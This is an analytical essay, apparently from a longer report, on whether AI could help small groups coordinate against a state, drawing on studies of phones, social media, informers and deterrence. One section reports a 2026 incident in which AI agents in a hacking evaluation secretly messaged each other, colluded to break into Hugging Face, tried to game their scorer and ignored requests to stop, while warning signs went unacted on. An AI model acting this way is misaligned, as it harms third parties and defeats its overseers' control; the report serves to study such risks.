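Plotters could also rely on the unwitting helpers that Bullock and colleagues warn about. A driver who thinks he is making an ordinary delivery can't betray a coup he doesn't know about. This would make it easier to keep a large plot secret, but only for tasks that look innocent. It wouldn't work for soldiers ordered to surround parliament, because they will realise that something is happening.

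### When AI agents coordinate with each other

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, February 2025) warned that groups of AI agents could develop abilities or goals that no single agent in the group has. It distinguished *miscoordination*, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from *conflict* between agents with different goals, and from *collusion*, where agents cooperate although people do not want them to. A large case of collusion came to light in July 2026.

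OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents to test how well its models could hack software, and intended each agent to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

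OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained access to parts of OpenAI's research systems.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they began looking for a way to cheat. Most of those that joined the attack were trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. They already had answers that would have passed, but they kept going because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found them. The attack therefore did nothing to improve their scores.

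The agents divided the work among themselves. METR estimates that one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active, and agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them to others. The agents also developed shared signals for pausing work, blocking a plan and claiming a task. In his own summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) adds that some agents deliberately ended their runs to gain information for the rest.

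This resembles a solution to Olson's free-rider problem, since a general method of cheating would have benefited every agent, including those that hadn't helped to find it. But the comparison with people is weak, because an agent that gave up its run risked a failed test, while a rebel risks prison or death. Nearly all the activity also came from copies of one internal OpenAI model, many of which had the same aim. Human plotters start with different ambitions and have to bargain over them.

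The incident is good evidence that AI agents can act together in large numbers, but poor evidence that a small group of people could make them do what it wanted. OpenAI says that "no human directed" the actions. Many agents drifted from their tasks, and some adopted goals from other agents' messages. Agents also interfered with each other's work and ignored requests to stop. The posted version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes an agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

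A plotter who released such a group could not be sure what it would do or whether it would go unnoticed. In early July, the agents were so active that they crashed one of OpenAI's internal services.

However, controlled teamwork between agents does exist. OpenAI trains some of its models to delegate parts of a shared task to other agents, and it believes the unauthorised communication grew out of this training. A human group could use the same ability for its own ends. It is unclear whether the agents would remain under control over weeks of difficult work on something their developer had tried to prevent.

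The exact numbers are uncertain. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, although METR says the report notes any other removal that was important to the conclusions.

### What human groups have done so far

Evidence about human groups comes mostly from terrorism and organised crime. The table shows how likely Kempkey and colleagues think each use of AI is to raise the rate of attempted catastrophic attacks. They give each use the same rating for raising the rate at which attempts succeed. Their ratings follow a scale used by British intelligence analysts, in which "unlikely" means 25 to 35 per cent, "realistic possibility" means 40 to 50 per cent and "likely or probable" means 55 to 75 per cent.

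| Use of AI | Near term | Later | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning an attack | Realistic possibility | Likely or probable | Moderate |
| Coordination between groups | Unlikely | Realistic possibility | Low |

These ratings cover only whether the rate would rise, so even "likely" could mean a small increase. They also assume that the groups can get capable AI. The difference between the rows still matters. AI can replace another person's help with planning, and Kempkey and colleagues find documented plots in which people used it to plan, though little evidence that it made the attacks more effective. For coordination between groups, they find only a plausible mechanism.

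In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, Wells (2025) found that terrorist adoption of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video) was "largely ad hoc and experimental". For example, a branch of Islamic State used AI-generated news bulletins to claim attacks in 2024, but this did not become a regular method. In a sample of posts by British far-right groups and personalities from early 2025, only about 2 per cent contained AI-generated material. None of the public cases he reviewed showed that AI had given anyone an ability that would have been hard to get otherwise.

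Organised criminals adopted AI faster than terrorists did, especially for fraud. Wells suggests this may be partly because criminals are pragmatic, while ideology can make terrorists reluctant to use a new tool. This matters for premise 2 because the groups that benefit first may want money more than power.

Some newer evidence suggests otherwise. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* reports on interviews that the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich held in 2025 and 2026 with former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. They described AI as a routine tool for solving problems and overcoming logistical obstacles, and Juelich said its use was faster and more systematic than she had expected. If that is typical, Wells's picture is out of date, but interviews with former members of one group cannot establish how typical it is. Using AI routinely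 for practical problems also does not necessarily help a group find new allies.

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) are more sceptical in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*. They accept that AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient, but find limited evidence that it greatly improves what terrorists can do, and argue that many predicted threats are still hypothetical.

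This record is a reason to doubt that AI has already transformed small groups, but it is a weaker guide to the next few years. Most of the cases involve chatbots and image generators, whereas the agents in the July 2026 incident worked for days and divided up tasks. Cases also become public mainly when a group fails or boasts, so a plot that used AI to stay small and quiet would be the least likely to appear.

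### Trust, monitoring and the state's own tools

Kempkey and colleagues think AI is unlikely to increase coordination between violent groups soon, mainly because of trust, ideology and competition. Even with perfect tools, people would still have reasons to distrust each other. Iran needed about four decades of training, funding and supplies to build its network of allied armed groups. AI might speed up communications and planning in such a network, but Kempkey and colleagues do not think it can yet replace the relationships between its members.

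Ideology may be a weaker barrier to cooperation than it seems. Groups with different beliefs already trade with each other when both gain. Kempkey and colleagues also cite a study of Indonesian terrorist networks in which personal trust in operational leaders mattered more than shared ideas. This makes it more plausible that AI could bring unlikely partners together, but they would still need personal trust, which is harder to establish. AI could even make trust scarcer, because a plotter who meets a sympathetic stranger online couldn't be sure the stranger is a real person.

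Monitoring by AI companies is another obstacle, and some groups already fear it. BISI's *ISIS's Adoption of Generative AI Tools* describes an April 2025 guide in which an Islamic State media organisation warned supporters about the data that AI tools collect. Such fear is itself useful, because people who distrust a service will use it less or tell it less.

How well companies would catch a real plot is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the July activity as unsafe. This may be true, since the tests ran with weaker safeguards. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. One OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board in late May. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20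 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

Monitoring also fails when no company oversees how a model is used. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable as the agents in the incident. Wells notes that criminals can already buy AI tools without the usual restrictions. A group willing to accept a somewhat weaker model can therefore avoid oversight, so the protection from monitoring depends on how far the best open models lag behind the monitored ones.

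Governments could also use much of the technology that would help plotters. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to let states analyse huge streams of data in real time and identify possible threats far more accurately than they can now. If plotters can use AI to sound out a thousand strangers, the police can use it to pose as potential recruits on the same scale, and a single false recruit is enough to make a plot fail.

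However, organisations that have AI tools do not always use them well. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose AI model identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department responded late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings. A small group can change its methods in an afternoon, while a police force may need new laws, budgets and training. The same tools could therefore favour challengers for a time, even if they eventually help the state more.

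## What phones and social media did for challengers and for states

Mobile phones and social media made it much easier for people to find each other and act together, and both governments and their opponents could use them. They are therefore the nearest precedent for premise 2, the claim that AI helps small groups coordinate more than it helps the state stop them. Because the technology reached some towns years before others, researchers can compare places with and without it. In some of these studies it helped challengers, and in others the state.

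### Rebels and phones in Africa

Many rural parts of Africa had no telephones until mobile networks arrived. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, asked whether the new networks made organised violence more common. They divided the continent into 10,674 squares, each about 55 kilometres across, and checked which had mobile coverage in 2007 and which had deadly political violence in 2008. About 37 per cent had coverage and 3.3 per cent had violence.

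Phone companies tend to build in more populous and richer areas first, so Pierskalla and Hollenbach adjusted for population, income, terrain, past conflict and distance from the capital. An average square without phone coverage had about a 1 per cent chance of violence. Coverage added 0.5 to 3 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. They also followed the same squares over three years and found that gaining coverage raised the chance by about 1 percentage point.

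They think phones help rebels limit free riding and time their attacks. A commander can call a distant unit to check that it is doing its share, and units that are far apart can attack at the same time. But the data cannot confirm this explanation because they show only where coverage and violence occurred. Bailard (2015) tested two possible mechanisms using data on ethnic groups and found mixed support for both.

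Phones might also increase the number of recorded attacks without causing any, because a reporter is more likely to hear about a killing in a village with phones. Pierskalla and Hollenbach answered that they counted only deadly events, which reporters are less likely to miss, and that the effect was weaker far from capitals, where missing reports should matter most. Two other researchers, Shapiro and Weidmann, doubted that reporting could explain the whole result but thought the true effect was probably much smaller than the estimates.

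One of the paper's own checks is also less reassuring than it looks. Because violence might affect where companies build towers, Pierskalla and Hollenbach estimated the effect of coverage using each country's score for regulatory quality. They argue that regulatory quality affects violence only through coverage. This method suggests that coverage raises the chance of violence by 18 to 29 percentage points, at least six times as much as their other estimates. That is hard to believe when only 3.3 per cent of squares had any violence. Countries with good regulators probably differ from the others in other ways that affect violence.

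### Protests in Africa and Russia

Phones also increased protests, though only at certain times. *Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020) compared mobile coverage with protests across Africa between 1998 and 2012. Lightning damages phone equipment, so coverage spread more slowly in areas with many storms. The paper used these differences in coverage, which had little to do with politics, to estimate the effect of phones. Lightning had no relationship with protests before phones arrived, which supports the method.

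*Liberation Technology*, the researchers' own summary in Microeconomic Insights, reports that phones increased protest only during economic downturns. When economic growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 per cent more in areas with full phone coverage than in areas with none. The researchers attribute about half of the effect to better information and half to coordination, because people with phones responded more strongly when their neighbours protested.

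The protest data come from news reports, so phones could again have affected which protests reporters heard about. But surveys that asked people whether they had protested gave similar results. A bigger limitation is that these phones could do little more than make calls and send texts.

In December 2011, fraud in a parliamentary election set off protests in many Russian cities. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) examined whether VK, the country's most popular social network, had contributed to the protests. Of the 625 cities in their sample, 133 had a protest on the first weekend after the election.

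Enikolopov and colleagues used VK's history to separate its effects from those of a city's politics. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006 and invited students at his university in St Petersburg to join. Their friends and relatives in their home cities then signed up. Cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years therefore had more VK users in 2011, while cities that sent more students a few years earlier or later did not. They estimate that 10 per cent more VK users raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 per cent.

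VK does not seem to have done this by turning people against the government. Cities with more users gave the ruling party more votes, and weeks before the election their residents were less likely to say they were ready to protest. VK also had a smaller effect in cities where users were split between VK and Facebook. People on each network discussed the fraud but could coordinate only with others on the same network. This is good evidence that a communication tool can bring people onto the streets without changing their opinions.

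The evidence from VK is much weaker for small groups. VK's effect was larger in bigger cities, and it appeared only once enough people in a city were using the network, whereas a dozen plotters can coordinate without such wide adoption.

These estimates come from the original paper, which had an error in two of its control variables. Enikolopov and colleagues corrected it in an *Online Corrigendum* (2023).

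The protests did not remove the government, and Vladimir Putin won the presidency again in March 2012. Durov left VK in 2014, saying that he had refused to give the security service data about Ukrainian protesters, and businessmen friendly to the Kremlin took full control of the company. A network that helps challengers can therefore come under the control of the state's allies within a few years.

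### When a bigger crowd keeps people at home

Global games assume that people are more willing to join a protest if they expect others to join. Davide Cantoni and three other economists tested this assumption in Hong Kong in *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019). Before the annual pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016, they asked university students whether they planned to go and how many others they thought would. The day before the march, they told a randomly chosen group how many students had said they would go.

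Students became less likely to march when they learned that more people were planning to go than they had thought, and more likely when they learned that fewer were. Olson's free-rider argument would predict this.

The result may not apply to more dangerous protests. The march was legal and had taken place every year for more than a decade, so a large crowd made a student little safer. Crowd size matters much more when police might open fire. Few of the students marched, so the size of the effect is also uncertain.

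Friends may affect protest turnout differently from strangers. For a later paper, *Persistent Political Engagement* (2021), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues paid some Hong Kong students to attend the 2017 march. Those students were more likely to march again the following year, but only if the researchers had also paid enough people in their social circle.

These experiments complicate the hope, or fear, that AI could start a revolt by revealing how many people secretly oppose a government, because some people who learned this would leave the protest to others. Telling people where and when to meet does not have this drawback, and Enikolopov and colleagues expect such practical help to increase turnout in any case.

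### Informers in Iraq

Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, found that mobile phones reduced insurgent violence in Iraq, even though the insurgents wanted phones. The insurgents attacked the water and electricity networks but spared the mobile network, and in 2005 an Iraqi official reported that they were threatening phone companies for putting up masts too slowly.

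The Iraq study compared the dates on which a phone company switched on about 2,400 towers between 2004 and 2009 with nearly 169,000 attacks on coalition and Iraqi government forces. Coalition troops recorded the attacks, so the data depended less on news reports than the African data did. In the 63 districts studied, adding about two towers to a district led to roughly one fewer attack in the following month, a 10 per cent drop. The effect faded after about two months.

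Shapiro and Weidmann found that attacks fell around phone towers that brought coverage to new areas, by about 40 per cent of the average level, but not around towers that only added capacity where people already had a signal. If phone companies had simply built towers where violence was about to fall, attacks should have fallen around both kinds.

Shapiro and Weidmann think violence fell mainly because phones made it safer to inform. A woman who saw men burying a bomb could call the authorities from home instead of meeting a soldier where her neighbours might see. The other possibility is that coalition forces were listening to insurgents' calls. Intercepted calls mostly help to find commanders who operate over a wide area, so they should reduce violence across a district but not especially near a new tower. Tips from residents should reduce violence both across the district and near the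 tower, and it fell in both.

The pattern of attacks also fits this explanation. Violence fell most in Sunni areas, where insurgents could most easily watch and punish people who informed on them. Near new towers, roadside bombs, which someone has to plant where others may see, became less common, but mortar attacks, which insurgents can launch from a distance, did not.

Intelligence records are secret, so nobody outside the military can test the explanation directly. The result near towers also depends on what counts as new coverage. If the definition includes only towers whose coverage area was at least 90 per cent new, the estimated effect is half as large as under the loosest definition and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

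Some more direct evidence comes from Basra, where British forces ran a telephone hotline for tips. *Information and Communication Technologies, Wartime Informing, and Insurgent Violence* uses declassified records of the calls. Insurgents tried to overwhelm the line, and on some days it received about 1,200 false calls for every five genuine tips. Even so, the tips appear to have reduced some kinds of violence.

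The informers in these studies were mostly bystanders. The earlier calculation counted only a plot's members, so it overstated the chance of secrecy for any plot that other people can see. Suppose again that ten members each have a 2 per cent chance of giving the plot away, but that fifty neighbours also notice something odd. If each neighbour has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the plot's chance of staying secret falls from 82 per cent to 49 per cent. If phones make informing safer and raise each neighbour's chance of reporting to 2 per cent, the plot's chance of staying secret falls to 30 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a technology can hurt a group even when its members use it perfectly.

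### Facial recognition in China

A state that can identify people by camera depends less on informers. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman used government contract records and news reports of local unrest to study facial recognition in China. They found that local authorities bought more of it after unrest in their area.

The researchers used changes in the weather to test whether the purchases worked. People protest more in good weather, but good weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more facial recognition. The firms that won the contracts also developed more new software afterwards, including products for commercial customers.

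The contracts show what the authorities bought but not how they used it, and a police force that buys cameras may also be improving in other ways. Censorship could also distort the news reports. Most unrest in China is local, for instance over unpaid wages, so the study is more informative about crowd control than about plots to seize the state.

People sometimes protest even when they know the state can identify them. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against covid controls despite surveillance. Police later tracked down some of the participants, partly by using phone data, but the government abandoned most of the controls within weeks.

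### Nepal in September 2025

In Nepal, technology seems to have helped people bring down the country's leaders. On 4 September 2025, the government ordered internet providers to block 26 social media platforms that had not registered under new rules. Young Nepalis were already angry about corruption and had been sharing posts about the luxurious lives of politicians' children. On 8 September, thousands of them marched in the capital, Kathmandu. Police fired on the crowd, and at least 19 people died that day.

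The government lifted the ban that night, but the next day crowds set fire to parliament and other government buildings, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. In all, more than 70 people died in the unrest.

Protesters used Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, to share plans and news, along with a good deal of rumour. After Oli resigned, members of a Discord server with more than 100,000 people debated who should lead the country. They chose Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, in a poll on the server, although only a small fraction of the members voted.

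The security forces had more to do with who took power than Discord did. The police lost control of Kathmandu on 9 September, and the army did little to stop the crowds until that night, when it took over the streets and imposed a curfew. The army chief then met representatives of the protesters. After several days of talks, the president appointed Karki interim prime minister on 12 September and dissolved parliament. Discord had helped find a candidate, but the job was vacant because of the crowds and the army's restraint.

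Karki's government held an election on 5 March 2026. The Rastriya Swatantra Party, a young party that had campaigned against the old leadership, won, and Balendra Shah, a former mayor of Kathmandu, became prime minister. The crisis led to an election within six months, but it did not put the people who ran the server in charge of the state.

It is hard to tell how much difference the platforms made. Anger over the ban and the killings gave people a reason to march that had nothing to do with Discord's features. Nepalis had also forced kings to give up power in 1990 and 2006, without Discord. The blackout clearly failed, as it had in Egypt in 2011, when President Hosni Mubarak's government shut down mobile phone service and he still lost power two weeks later.

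Nepal is weak evidence that a small group could take over a state in this way. The server was useful because almost anyone could join, but that meant police officers and foreigners could too. Still, the poll shows that when a government collapses suddenly, a few thousand people who are already talking to each other can strongly influence who governs next.

### Why the results differ

Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, built a model to explain why phones increase violence in some conflicts and reduce it in others. Rebels first choose how much violence to commit. The local community then decides how much to tell the government. The probability that the government ends up controlling the area is

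p = γ(i + e)

where i is the information that residents share, e is what the government learns in other ways, such as by intercepting calls, and γ (gamma) is its ability to act on what it knows. Phones can change several parts of the model at once.

| What phones may change | Usual effect on violence |
|---|---|
| Rebels can organise attacks more cheaply | More |
| Residents can inform with less risk of retaliation | Less |
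| The government can intercept more communications | Less |
| The government can make better use of information | Less |

Suppose a capable government has a γ of 0.8 and an e of 0.1. If nobody informs, it has an 8 per cent chance of controlling the area. If residents share everything they know, i rises to 0.9 and the government's chance rises to 80 per cent. Informing would hurt the rebels so much that they will usually limit their violence to what residents will tolerate. Phones can therefore reduce violence even if hardly anyone calls, because the rebels know that people could.

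If γ is only 0.2, the same information raises the government's chance from 2 per cent to 20 per cent. The rebels may fight on and accept that people will inform on them. Shapiro and Siegel warn that their model suits capable governments better than very weak ones, so this second result is only a rough guide. But Pierskalla and Hollenbach explain the difference between their findings and those from Iraq in much the same way. Many African governments could not monitor phones well and had few programmes for collecting tips, whereas the American military supported Iraq's government.

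The effect of phones also depends on how people communicated before. If rebels could already talk safely, phones help them little and give the state new ways to collect information. Phones help much more if roadblocks had kept rebels apart and the state cannot intercept calls.

Both findings could also be true of the same places. Phones might make an area more likely to have some violence, but reduce the amount where fighting is already under way. Shapiro and Siegel raise this idea, but none of these studies tested it.

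Informers matter much less to a crowd because it has no secret to betray. A crowd needs a shared grievance, which is probably why phones increased protest in Africa only during economic downturns. A small group planning to seize power does have a secret, so it is more like an insurgent cell in Iraq than a crowd in Kathmandu. On this evidence, premise 2 is more plausible where the state is weak or widely hated. Where the state can act on tips and many residents prefer it to the challengers, easier communication has tended to help the state.

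### How AI differs from a phone

Phones and social networks carried messages between people, who still had to do everything else. A rebel group with phones needed about as many fighters, drivers and lookouts as before, and any of them could inform on the group. AI can take over some of the work, so a group might need fewer members. None of these studies measures the effect of such a change, which could make AI more useful to plotters than phones were. Having fewer members would do less to reduce the risk from neighbours, who can still notice strange deliveries or men with guns.

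AI could also make states less dependent on information from residents. In Iraq, much depended on whether ordinary people chose to phone in what they knew. In Shapiro and Siegel's model, e is the share of useful information the government already has. Residents can add only what it lacks, so their share, i, can never be more than 1 − e. If AI surveillance raised e from 0.1 to 0.9, residents could supply at most a tenth of the useful information, and it would hardly matter whether they supported the government. Such a state would be harder for a small group to challenge, but it would also have less reason to care what its people thought.

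Insurgents had to make their false calls to the Basra hotline themselves. An AI system could make thousands of them in different voices, each with a plausible story, while the police could use AI to compare the stories and discard the fakes. The hotline's records cannot show which side would gain more.

The largest difference between phones and AI may be who has access. Anyone in Iraq who could afford a handset could use the same network, including insurgents, soldiers and the people who informed on the insurgents. An AI company could keep its most capable system to itself, leaving both the police and the public without anything comparable.

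## What makes a state's superior force a credible deterrent

Premise 3 is that a state's superior force could stop deterring small groups. Some governments have fallen to opponents they could have crushed, and others have lost long wars to much weaker enemies. Whether force deters potential challengers depends on what they expect the state to do with it.

### Threats and assurances

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. Brute force takes or blocks something directly, and it works on floods as well as armies. Coercion works through the fear of future pain, so it needs a victim who can choose. Police use brute force when they carry a limp protester to a van, and coercion when they twist her arm until she walks there.

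Schelling noted that prisons meant to keep dangerous people off the streets succeed by holding many of them, while prisons meant to deter succeed when few people have to be locked up. A government that has imprisoned thousands of rebels has shown that it can catch people, but also that its threats did not deter the ones it caught.

To deter, a threat has to be credible and come with an assurance that those who comply will be safe. Schelling's example in *The Art of Commitment* is "One more step and I shoot", which deters a man only if he believes he will be safe if he stops. If he expects to be shot either way, he may as well charge. For the same reason, a government that wants rebels to surrender has to make them believe its offer of amnesty.

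Schelling thought that a threat to defend one's own country against foreign invaders was usually believable without any special effort. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that those troops would defend France. By the same reasoning, a government's threat to fight for its own survival should be among the most believable threats. It may be less believable against a domestic group, because soldiers who would readily fire on an invading army may hesitate to fire on their neighbours.

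Weak actors can deter strong ones too. Schelling took an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a small, shabby chemist always carries explosives. The London police know what he does but leave him alone, because they believe he would blow himself up along with anyone who tried to arrest him.

### Five conditions at home

To deter a group within its own borders by threatening punishment, a state has to meet five conditions:

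1. It can identify the group.
2. It can reach something the group values, such as its members' freedom, their money or their cause.
3. It can act in time, before the group has won.
4. Its leaders will accept the political and human cost of acting.
5. Its forces will obey.

The first two conditions are usually easy to meet between states, because a country that attacks another has a known capital, an army and a population. A secret group may have none of these. The fifth condition is also harder to meet at home, where soldiers may share the challengers' language, religion or grievances.

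Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, add that the group must understand the threat and that costs and benefits must influence its decisions enough for the threat to deter it. They also point out that carrying out the threat must not leave the state worse off in the long run, or the group can expect the state to back down.

### A simple model

A model with invented numbers can show how these conditions combine. A group is deterred if

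(1 − p) × q × L > p × G

where p is its chance of success, G is what it would gain, L is what it would lose if punished, and q is the chance that a failed attempt leads to punishment. To find q, multiply the probability that the state identifies the group (attribution), the probability that its leaders then order the punishment (will) and the probability that its forces carry out the order (obedience). A group that stays at home gains and loses nothing, and a group that wins escapes punishment.

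Suppose G is 100, L is 300, will is 0.7 and obedience is 0.9. If attribution is 0.8, q is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.504. Lowering attribution to 0.2 reduces q to 0.126.

| Attribution | Chance of success | Expected punishment | Expected gain | Does deterrence hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 75.6 | 50 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 18.9 | 50 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 34.0 | 10 | Yes |

A state that rarely identifies its enemies can still deter them if they would probably fail to overthrow it, as in the last row. With attribution at 0.2, the group acts only if it thinks its chance of success is above about 27 per cent. With attribution at 0.8, the threshold is about 60 per cent.

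Harsher punishment is a poor substitute for attribution. In the second row, the penalty L would have to rise from 300 to about 800 to restore deterrence. Judges and soldiers might also be less willing to impose such a severe penalty, which would lower q again.

The model also shows why assurances matter. Suppose the state has good attribution, as in the first row, but also punishes one in ten people who have done nothing, and just as severely. The group's expected loss is then 30 if it stays at home and 25.6 if it makes an attempt (the expected punishment of 75.6 minus the expected gain of 50), so it does better by acting.

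What the state can reach determines L, and how quickly it acts affects p. These two of the five conditions do not appear in q. Soldiers who refuse to fight make punishment less likely and success more likely. If obedience in the first row fell from 0.9 to 0.5, and the chance of success rose to 0.65 as a result, the expected punishment would drop to 29.4 and the expected gain would rise to 65.

Real plotters do not know these probabilities. Many overestimate their chances, or care more about revenge or honour than about what they could lose. The three parts of q also affect each other, because leaders who doubt that their troops will obey may prefer not to give the order.

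### Leipzig and Beijing in 1989

East Germany's leaders faced that choice on 9 October 1989, when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig after the Monday prayers. The authorities had brought in several thousand police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and local hospitals had prepared for casualties. Three days earlier, a militia commander had threatened in the local newspaper to defend socialism with weapons if necessary. The country's leaders had also publicly supported China's killing of protesters that June, so the marchers had good reason to take the threat seriously.

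Nobody fired on the crowd, which was larger than the authorities had expected. Some militiamen had refused to turn out, and three local party officials had joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief in Leipzig, asked Berlin for instructions, received no clear answer in time and told his forces to hold back. Erich Honecker, who had led East Germany for 18 years, lost his post nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

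Nobody ordered the forces in Leipzig to shoot, so they had no such order to disobey. Doubts about whether they would obey probably contributed to the decision not to give the order, but so did a divided leadership in Berlin and the knowledge that Soviet troops would stay in their barracks. The case is therefore better evidence that a threat can collapse than that soldiers' consciences caused this one to.

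In Beijing, the state overcame open refusal. When the government declared martial law on 20 May 1989, residents stopped the army's trucks by standing in front of them. Schelling had described this tactic in a note about Gandhi's followers, who lay down on railway tracks. The tactic leaves only the driver able to prevent bloodshed, so it works if the driver would rather stop. The troops withdrew to the edge of the city. General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men against the protesters, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison.

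On the night of 3 June, soldiers from many units shot their way to Tiananmen Square. They killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. Xu's army took part under another commander.

A state with many military units can survive some of them refusing orders. Suppose it has ten units, needs three, and each has a 50 per cent chance of obeying. If the units decide independently, the chance that at least three obey is about 95 per cent. But officers watch each other, as they do in Singh's account of coups. If all ten follow the first to decide, the chance falls to 50 per cent. China's leaders brought in units from distant regions, which made it less likely that one refusal would spread.

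Soldiers' reluctance to shoot protects crowds far more than it protects small groups. The marchers in Leipzig were unarmed and included people much like the militiamen's own relatives. A conscript who would never fire on them might be willing to fire on twenty gunmen in the parliament building. Plotters can expect soldiers to stand aside only if the soldiers sympathise with them, or are unsure who will win and don't want to risk dying in the fight.

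### The Wagner mutiny

Russian forces had both reasons to hesitate in June 2023. The Wagner Group was a private military company that had fought for Russia in Ukraine, and its founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had spent months publicly insulting the country's military leaders. On 24 June, his men took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don without a fight. A column then drove to within a few hundred kilometres of Moscow. It met little resistance on the ground, but Russian aircraft attacked it, and Wagner shot several of them down, killing at least ten airmen.

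The state had no difficulty identifying Prigozhin, because he announced online what he was doing. That morning, President Vladimir Putin called it treason on television and promised to punish those responsible. By evening, Prigozhin had agreed to turn back, in a deal negotiated by the leader of Belarus, and the authorities dropped the charges within days.

It is unclear why so few units tried to stop the column. Most of Russia's combat troops were in Ukraine, local commanders may have had no orders, and many soldiers respected Wagner. Some may have been waiting to see who won. Prigozhin turned back before he reached the capital's main defences, so nobody knows whether they would have held.

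Poor assurance probably helped cause the mutiny. The Defence Ministry had told private forces to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's independence. Prigozhin therefore had a lot to lose by doing nothing, like the innocent people in the model whom the state punishes anyway.

Yevgeny Prigozhin died in a plane crash with other Wagner leaders two months after the mutiny. Western officials suspected that the Kremlin had ordered his killing, which the Kremlin denied. If they were right, the punishment may discourage future mutinies. But it could also make rebels who have already begun less likely to stop, because they now have less reason to trust an offer of amnesty.

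Wagner is a poor model for most non-state actors because it had thousands of experienced fighters, armoured vehicles and air defences, and the Russian state had supplied most of its weapons and money. The mutiny is evidence that a state's forces may hesitate when a strong, familiar group moves quickly. They might have responded very differently to a group of strangers with a tenth of Wagner's strength.

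### Weapons that threaten too much

Russia's nuclear arsenal, the largest in the world, was useless against Wagner's column of trucks as it drove north on a motorway between Russian cities. The Soviet Union had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads in 1991, but they did not stop its republics from leaving.

Schelling's book gives a smaller example of the same problem. He thought American tanks might lack credibility against rioters because they "threaten too much". A crowd can surround a tank and climb on it if everyone knows the crew will not use its machine guns. He noted that the army protected the tanks with a device that gave a mild electric shock, which was a far weaker threat, but people believed it.

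In the model, a nuclear weapon makes L enormous, but the will to use it is practically zero, so the expected punishment is too. A government that used one against plotters in a block of flats would kill its own taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Nuclear weapons can still help a government indirectly by discouraging foreign armies from intervening on the rebels' side. But detectives, informers and a few reliable battalions are more useful against a group hidden among the state's citizens, so measuring the state by its total firepower greatly exaggerates its advantage over such a group.

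### Why strong powers lose to weak ones

A state may also identify its enemies, reach them and fight them for years, and still give up. France controlled Indochina for over sixty years with a local army of about 15,000 men, but by 1954 nearly 200,000 could not hold it. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, attributed such defeats to the difference in what each side had at stake. The insurgents were fighting for survival, whereas the outside power could lose the war and carry on much as before. Its citizens would therefore accept only limited losses, and the insurgents could win by holding out until the losses exceeded that limit.

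The limits on American force in Vietnam and French force in Algeria were political. At its peak, the American force in Vietnam was about a quarter of 1 per cent of the American population, so the United States could have sent many more soldiers. In Algiers, French troops destroyed the rebels' network in the city, but their use of torture helped turn people in France against the war, and France left Algeria in 1962.

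The costs also made soldiers less willing to obey. Mack describes mutinies, mass desertion and murders of overzealous officers among American troops in the last years of the Vietnam War, and says some senior officers wanted to leave before morale collapsed completely. He thought dictatorships would face similar pressures, though mostly within the ruling elite. When he finished the article, the Portuguese dictatorship was still fighting to keep its African colonies, but officers tired of those wars overthrew it before the article appeared.

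In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) tested a rival explanation on wars between 1800 and 1998. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, to allow for its commitments elsewhere, and kept only the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. By this measure, the United States and its allies were about 53 times as powerful as North Vietnam.

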